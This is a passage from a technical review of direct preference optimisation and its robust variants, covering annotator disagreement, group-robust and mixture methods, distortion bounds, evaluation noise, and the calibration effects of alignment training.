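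Another weakness is that the ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the population gives two answers rewards of 6 and 1, and the other half gives them 3 and 9. DPO ranks the second answer higher, and it also has the higher average reward. Adding a third answer, which everyone rates at 2 and nobody likes best, makes DPO rank the first answer higher than the second. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards estimated from the responses of political groups. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136.

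Most DPO datasets have only two answers per prompt, so the Borda ranking is usually just the majority's choice. The mix of alternatives should matter mainly when the model generalises between prompts, for instance by learning how long or how cautious a good answer is.

A different loss cannot recover the average reward from anonymous votes. To prove this, Shirali and colleagues take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and then add enough indifferent people that the original group makes up only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly every vote is now equally likely to go either way. As γ grows, populations with opposite average preferences produce almost the same data.

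### How much of the disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

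They then read samples of these pairs and looked for reasons. A pair could have several:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about technical depth and about whether and how the model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

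The figures support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The researchers inferred the reasons from the texts, and none of their ten categories covers a careless click, so a misclick on a pair with one long answer and one short one would probably count as a disagreement about length. Nobody asked the annotators again to see whether they would give the same answer. The study does show that contested pairs usually contain a difference that reasonable people could disagree about, so treating them all as noise is risky.

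Reward models still strongly favour one answer when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, and its rewards for the two answers typically differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner. The gap was still 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those with strong preferences in both directions. Models trained on every individual vote also scored one answer well above the other on diverging pairs. The study did not test DPO, but DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as some of these models.

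Anthropic's dialogues, which many of the flipped-label experiments described earlier used, contain labels that conflict because annotators had different instructions. They labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, so which answer to a dangerous request counts as better depends on the instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. Some of the labels that a method flags as wrong in this dataset may simply have been given under the other instruction.

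If the detector is an already aligned model, it may also flag correct minority labels because it has learned the majority's preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a preference dataset that records annotators' cultural backgrounds. The average internal representations of chosen and rejected answers differed clearly in a pre-trained model, but much less or not at all in the aligned version of the same model. They conclude that models aligned to one set of preferences are poor judges of another.

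### When annotators' groups are known

If every label comes with the annotator's group, the developer can directly limit how badly the model fits any one group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO or IPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They give each group a weight that grows exponentially with the losses on its pairs, adjusted for the group's size. The model trains on the weighted losses, so a group that it fits badly gains influence until the fit improves.

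The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. Without this, if everyone in one group prefers A and everyone in the other prefers B, the higher of the two groups' losses is smallest at a margin of zero, which leaves the reference model's odds between A and B unchanged. This is true whether the groups are split 50/50 or 90/10.

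Ramesh and colleagues tested the IPO version on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-fitted country and narrowed the gap between countries. But the chosen answer in each pair was the most popular one in that country, so the experiment ignored disagreement within countries. The researchers also note that the method offers little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard to fit, and that protecting the worst group can lower average performance.

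It is also vulnerable to noise. If 10% of a group's labels are flipped at random, the group's average loss cannot fall below 0.33, and if 30% are flipped, it cannot fall below 0.61. Training would put more and more weight on the noisier group even after the model had learned all it could from that group's labels.

### When groups have to be inferred

Developers often don't know which groups matter. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) infers hidden types of annotator and trains a policy (a version of the model) for each type. Like RE-PO, it uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating each annotator's type and training the policies on those estimates. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) does the same for individual pairs. It calculates the probability that each pair belongs to each policy, uses these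 probabilities as training weights, and then updates each policy's share of the mixture.

A single label is weak evidence of an annotator's type. Suppose that two types are equally common, and that an annotator's label has a probability of 70% under the first type's policy and 30% under the second's. The annotator has a 70% chance of being the first type. Five such independent labels from the same annotator raise that chance to 98.6%, because each label multiplies the odds by 7/3. The method therefore benefits greatly from knowing which labels came from the same person.

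Anonymous pairwise comparisons may not identify the types of annotator. Suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair of answers then splits 50/50. Every pair also splits 50/50 if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although one type's favourite is now B instead of A. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore argue for ternary preferences, in which an annotator compares three answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls rankings of three or more answers "necessary for identification", which is too strong for this example, because two comparisons by the same person would be enough. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second.

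Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace this information. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two simulated annotators without knowing who gave which label. But the model in that toy example specified in advance that there were two annotators and how they made their choices. Shirali and colleagues also object that expectation-maximisation adds a lot of complexity and is not guaranteed to find the right types.

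### Training one policy on the average reward

Shirali and colleagues want a single policy that maximises the average reward across types, and they show how much annotator information this takes. The smallest useful amount is to know that two labels came from the same person. Let P be the probability that a random person chooses answer 1, and J the probability that the same person would choose it twice. They estimate the variance of the reward gap between people as

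V = (J − P²)/σ′(m)²

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. In the two situations at the start, J − P² is zero if the minority labels are independent flips and 0.21 if they reflect lasting tastes. A model trained on pairs of labels from the same person can estimate J, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The method then replaces DPO's predicted probability σ(m) with

σ(m) + (α/2) σ″(m) V

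where σ″ is the second derivative and α sets the strength of the correction. In a small simulation with three types, DPO favoured the answers that the middle type liked best. The corrected version favoured the other two types' favourites, which had the highest average reward.

But the correction is too weak for the earlier 90/10 example. The true variance there is 10.9, but the formula gives only about 0.6, and with α = 1 the model still ranks the offensive answer higher. Someone with a reward gap of 10.5 chooses almost as consistently as someone with a gap of 5, so even repeated votes barely distinguish them.

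The best policy can be learned exactly if every pair has one label from each type. If each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types choose answer 1 rather than all choose answer 2 equal e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. Running DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by the number of types, therefore recovers the average gap. This loss discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must also discard those pairs.

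They tested this loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The new loss correctly ordered 71.7% of test pairs by average reward, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. For each pair, they had redrawn the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels. A developer could instead use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, relabelling the pairs and running ordinary DPO, but would still need to know each annotator's type.

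Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no information about the annotators. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the labels conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the preference for harmful answers in the test above from 25% to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. The approach suits conflicts in which one side is worried about harm, but it does not help when people disagree about whether answers should be long or short.

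### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the damage that pooling votes can do. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They model people as choosing one answer over another with probability σ(b × difference in utility), where b measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. This b is a property of the people and is unrelated to DPO's β.

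If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

even with unlimited data. The proof constructs a small minority that values one answer at 1, and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50/50, so the data do not reveal which answer is special. Its average utility is nevertheless higher by the factor above, because strong preferences affect votes less than proportionally.

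Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, without assigning rewards to answers. DPO does worse. When b is large its distortion is at least about b, twice the optimum, and the proven upper limit is the square of the optimal value:

| b | Best possible guarantee, reached by Nash learning | Upper limit for DPO |
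|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

These figures for DPO apply only if there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. With a limit, DPO's distortion can grow exponentially in b, while Nash learning's stays the same. The bad case arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the trained model can hardly ever give. DPO then ranks the other answers by how they fare against that one, which can be a poor guide to which of them people prefer. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether DPO does this badly when the compared answers come from the reference model, as they roughly do in many current datasets. Their results are also worst cases for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, so they do not predict the distortion in a typical training run.

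### One compromise or several policies

When people want different things, there is a limit to how well a single policy can serve them, however well their preferences are aggregated. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers who want summaries of different lengths. The first group assigns long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second assigns 0, 1 and 4, and the third assigns 0, 1 and 0. Always writing long summaries gives an average reward of 1.33, as does always writing short ones. DPO trains the policy to slightly favour medium summaries, but always writing those gives an average of only 1. Giving each group its favourite length gives an average of 3.

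Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured a similar effect with real ratings. Their method, GLHF, learns a policy that depends on the user's groups, which can overlap. It achieves the optimal distortion limit for every group at once, provided that the developer names the groups in advance and knows each user's membership during both training and use. They took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and compared the distortion of the worst-served group:

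| Policy | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, training one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The experiment involved choices from a short fixed list, with no language model to train, and the researchers picked the groups partly because their preferences differed. Group information helps only if it predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it does not, the worst-case limit is no better than for a single policy.

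One practical reason for a compromise is that developers often do not know who is using the model. Another is that small groups may supply too little data to learn from. A compromise can also be justified on principle, because a widely accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than pleasing each user, as Shirali and colleagues point out. For example, a group that prefers a false answer should not necessarily get one.

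Training a single policy still requires someone to decide what counts as a good compromise. The medium summary has the lowest average reward of the three, but it is the only one that no group rates at zero, so it is the best choice under a rule that protects the worst-off group. Pairwise votes cannot justify that rule, because adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would change which group looks worst off without changing any votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they regard the choice of weights as a social and political question.

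Zhang and colleagues found several causes of disagreement, which suggests handling conflicts according to their cause. Length and formatting are the most common causes, and a model can adapt both with little risk if users say what they want. Refusals of dangerous requests are better governed by one rule for everybody. About a fifth of contested pairs have an ambiguous prompt, and the best response to these may be to ask what the user meant. But Zhang and colleagues also found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and penalise models for asking such questions.

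## Evidence on whether these methods improve alignment

When independent researchers tuned plain DPO as carefully as its rivals, most of the rivals' published advantages over it shrank or disappeared. However, these researchers mostly used AI-generated labels, which are a poor test of whether robust losses can cope with human error. The few tests on human labels give mixed results, and most come from the groups that invented the methods.

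### How large a gain has to be

If a model wins half of the 805 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/805), or 1.8 percentage points. If two models answered separate sets of 805 prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and a gain would have to reach 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level.

In practice both models answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which removes the variation that the two models share. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √(2(1 − ρ)):

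| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the middle row is typical. Much of the remaining noise comes from models answering the same prompt differently each time, so averaging over several answers helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that even with paired tests, 11 of 40 rankings on one popular leaderboard are too close to resolve.

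The standard errors reported for AlpacaEval 2 are often smaller than 1.8 points, partly because the judge gives probabilities instead of a plain win or loss. But they account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

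Variation between training runs adds more noise. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the smallest significant gain in the middle row rises from 3.5 points to 4.4. Choosing the best of many settings also biases the score upward. Suppose 24 settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will overstate that setting's quality by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.7 points if only three settings are tried. A new method with 24 attempts would then appear to beat an equally good baseline with three by 2.2 points on average. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing its DPO settings on separate prompts, and also reports the spread over three training seeds.

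Most published gains over DPO are between 1 and 4 points and come from a single run, so few are convincing individually. Consistent gains on several models, like those of γ-PO, are better evidence, but tuning the new method more than the baseline could also produce them.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods with the same hyperparameter search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates. The methods included DPO, IPO and SimPO but not cDPO or rDPO. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, DPO, IPO and SimPO won between 91.2% and 91.6% of comparisons. On UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard, IPO 19.1% and SimPO 21.5%, with confidence intervals of up to 2 points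 either way.

SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score on both of the larger models, so Gorbatovski and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. More clearly, losses that score each answer separately did worse on those models than losses that compare the two answers, as DPO does. Nearly all the robust losses modify DPO's comparison, so this evidence suggests that the choice among them should matter less than the choice between comparing answers and scoring them separately.

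*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using a grid of three values for each of three settings. DPO and IPO were among the best. But the study used a 2-billion-parameter model and measured win rates on only 200 prompts, with a judge that was correct about 70% of the time. With such a judge, a true win rate of 60% becomes a measured 54%, and the standard error on 200 prompts is 3.5 points, so the study can identify bad methods but not rank the good ones. Its version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, unlike standard DPO.

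Other comparisons of IPO and DPO have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, IPO did well on difficult reasoning tests, while DPO did better at following instructions.

The largest test of DPO variants is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 losses, five times each. The test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are some of the results:

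| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| "RobustDPO" (a worst-case method) | 50.9% | 2.1 | +1.1 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – |
| FocalPO | 47.0% | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. But scores varied so much between runs that cDPO would have needed a gain of nearly 6 points to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Li later found that a bug had kept the training data in the same order for every seed. With the bug fixed, IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1% across three seeds,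 and both varied by less than a point. This is good evidence for IPO on this task and model, although DPO scored higher in single runs at 7 billion parameters, 83.9% to 81.4%.

Li used default settings for the methods instead of tuning them, and SimPO's settings look wrong. With β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, a typical token in the chosen answer has to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer to meet the margin. Under the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, the factor can be as low as 1.65. SimPO's poor result is therefore weak evidence about the method. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, with no deliberately flipped labels, so there was little label noise for a noise-correcting loss to correct.

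### An independent test with noisy labels

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a classifier on 500 pairs and used it to label up to 50,000. They then compared losses on these labels, which contain realistic errors. They conclude that IPO tolerates such labels, while DPO's performance degrades. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Anthropic's dialogues, the model trained with IPO on the classifier's labels won or tied 86% of comparisons with the model trained with IPO on the original labels. The same comparison for DPO gave 34%.

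It is strange that worse labels produced a much better model, and a second control suggests a problem with the IPO runs. Galatolo and Beloucif also trained five models on three datasets with random labels. DPO did better with the classifier's labels than with random ones in 13 of the 15 combinations, but IPO did in only 3. On Nectar, where the classifier matched 75% to 80% of the recorded labels, IPO did better with random labels on all five models.

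A possible explanation is that random labels give IPO an average target of zero, which keeps the model near its starting point, while informative labels let it move further away and the training then damages it. On Anthropic's dialogues, two of the five IPO models trained on classifier labels lost to their starting models. All the losses shared one learning rate, which may have been too high for IPO. Galatolo and Beloucif report large differences between losses, and the differences are large, but IPO's apparent robustness may come from failed training. The ranking of the losses also depends on the data. On UltraFeedback, the change to classifier labels hurt KTO, a loss that scores answers one at a time, more than it hurt DPO.

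Their results for label smoothing are more encouraging. They trained the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on classifier labels and compared it with DPO on the original labels:

| Smoothing rate | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 24.4% | 57.2% |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.4 | 24.6% | 42.6% | 32.8% |

Smoothing helped here, but it made DPO worse in the tests by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. The labels here were much noisier than in most of those tests, and this model sometimes produced broken text after DPO training on them. Smoothing at 0.4 also cuts the initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.1. It may have helped mainly by limiting how far training moved a fragile model, and a lower learning rate might have done the same.

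### What the noise tests leave out

Many experiments use no human labels, so they contain no human labelling errors. In the SimPO set-up that γ-PO and several other methods follow, a reward model labels every pair, and UltraFeedback's original labels come from an AI judge. If a robust loss improves the win rate in these experiments, the trained model may be less affected by the labelling model's mistakes, or it may match that model's preferences more closely. When a similar model judges the answers, the win rate doesn't show which of these happened.

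Most of the remaining tests flip labels at random. This exaggerates how often clear preferences are wrong, because real annotators err more on near ties. Random flips also make the errors easier to detect, as the tests of PLC-DPO showed, and they leave out biases that annotators share, which no loss can identify from the labels alone.

Tests on labels with natural human errors are fewer and less favourable. rDPO beat DPO on Anthropic's original labels, but the learning rate was not tuned separately for each method. RE-PO gained 3 to 4 points on MultiPref, using information about which annotator gave each label. γ-PO showed no consistent gain on HelpSteer3. Even plain DPO can be unreliable on such data. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried two implementations of DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and could not reproduce the published results. DPO did not beat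 the starting model, and its results varied a lot between runs. If DPO is that unstable, one run per method is not enough to compare it with a robust loss.

Human evaluation is even rarer. Galatolo and Beloucif asked four people to judge 250 pairs of answers, about 40 for each of six comparisons. The raters agreed with the AI judge that DPO did worse with classifier labels than with the original ones, winning about 21% of comparisons and losing over 60%, and that IPO did better with classifier labels. But when the raters compared classifier labels with random ones for DPO on a Llama model, each won 28.1% of the time, although the paper describes the classifier labels as clearly better. A high score from an AI judge also doesn't guarantee pleasant answers. *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in the researcher-written newsletter Interconnects, describes models that scored well on length-controlled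 AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

### Truthfulness, calibration and safety

A model can win more preference comparisons while also giving more wrong answers with high confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Across five model families, the instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

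They also followed one model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, through its published stages of training. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
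| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of confident errors more than doubled during the DPO stage. Much of this happened because the model became more confident in general, including when it was right, but its confidence also became less reliable. The stages before and after DPO had similar effects.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but question formatting also matters. Llama 3 made 637 confident errors with the chat format and 108 without it, while the base model made 18. Most of Llama 3's increase therefore came from the format.

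Their remedy is to cap the DPO margin. The loss becomes −log σ(min(m, M)), where M is at most 3.8 and is lower when the reference model is uncertain. Once a pair reaches the cap, it has no further effect on training. Plain DPO already gives a pair at m = 3.8 a gradient weight of only 0.02, so the cap should matter mainly in long runs. This is what they found with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

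| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped margin | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |

The cap removed only 2% of confident errors after one training pass and 35% after eight, but developers seldom train with DPO for that long. The exact size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the paper gives the reduction after three passes as 14.7% in one place and 21.9% in another.

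If large margins cause the overconfidence, cDPO and IPO might reduce it because their target margins are finite. rDPO and the symmetric losses might increase it, because they keep increasing the margin even where annotators disagree. Win rates would not show either effect, but measuring calibration on held-out questions would add little work to any of these experiments.

There is even less evidence on safety. Spangher and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels but scored the results with a single reward model, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. In their reward-model tests, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this is a real risk with that dataset.

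Gains may not carry over to other abilities either. After Li trained models on school mathematics with six methods, their average scores on three tests of general reasoning were between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. On harder mathematics problems, scores for the five methods Li tested differed by about half a point.

### Better labels, more labels and fresh answers

A developer with noisy data can also improve the data itself, by reducing label errors or collecting more pairs. In Im and Li's formula, the number of pairs needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Lowering the flip rate from 20% to 10% therefore helps roughly as much as collecting 78% more pairs.

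Galatolo and Beloucif tested this trade-off directly by comparing DPO on 50,000 classifier labels with DPO on smaller numbers of original labels from Anthropic's dialogues. For four of the five models, the classifier labels worked about as well as 1,000 to 2,500 original labels, and for the fifth, about as well as fewer than 1,000. The formula predicts a similar range. At the classifier's match rate of 57% to 62%, 50,000 of its labels should be equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 2,900 original ones. The agreement may be partly luck, because the classifier's errors were not random.

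Filtering takes fewer resources, and plain DPO on filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset in tests by Fujisawa and colleagues. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) removes difficult pairs before running DPO, but most of the competing results in its main table come from the SimPO paper, so differences in training could explain part of its advantage. More elaborate selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection of pairs with random selection over several seeds and finds that random selection is hard to beat.

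Another option is to use online methods, which sample fresh answers from the model during training. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement learning method scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. Li attributes this gain to online training, but the two methods also used different losses and feedback. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, which is not online, beat DPO by 5.3 points. The online method took about six times as long to train as this fine-tuning. Fresh answers also need fresh labels, which will repeat the original labels' bias if they come from the same biased annotator or model.

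### What developers use

The robust losses are easy to try because the TRL library includes cDPO, rDPO and IPO as options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to switch from DPO to IPO by changing one setting, and recommends IPO for noisy labels and for runs with several passes through the data. The mixed results above do not support this recommendation as a general rule, although IPO's finite target makes it plausible.

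Published training recipes for large open models are simpler. Tülu 3 was trained with fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Llama 3's reward model was trained without rating-based margins. Both models date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what developers do now.
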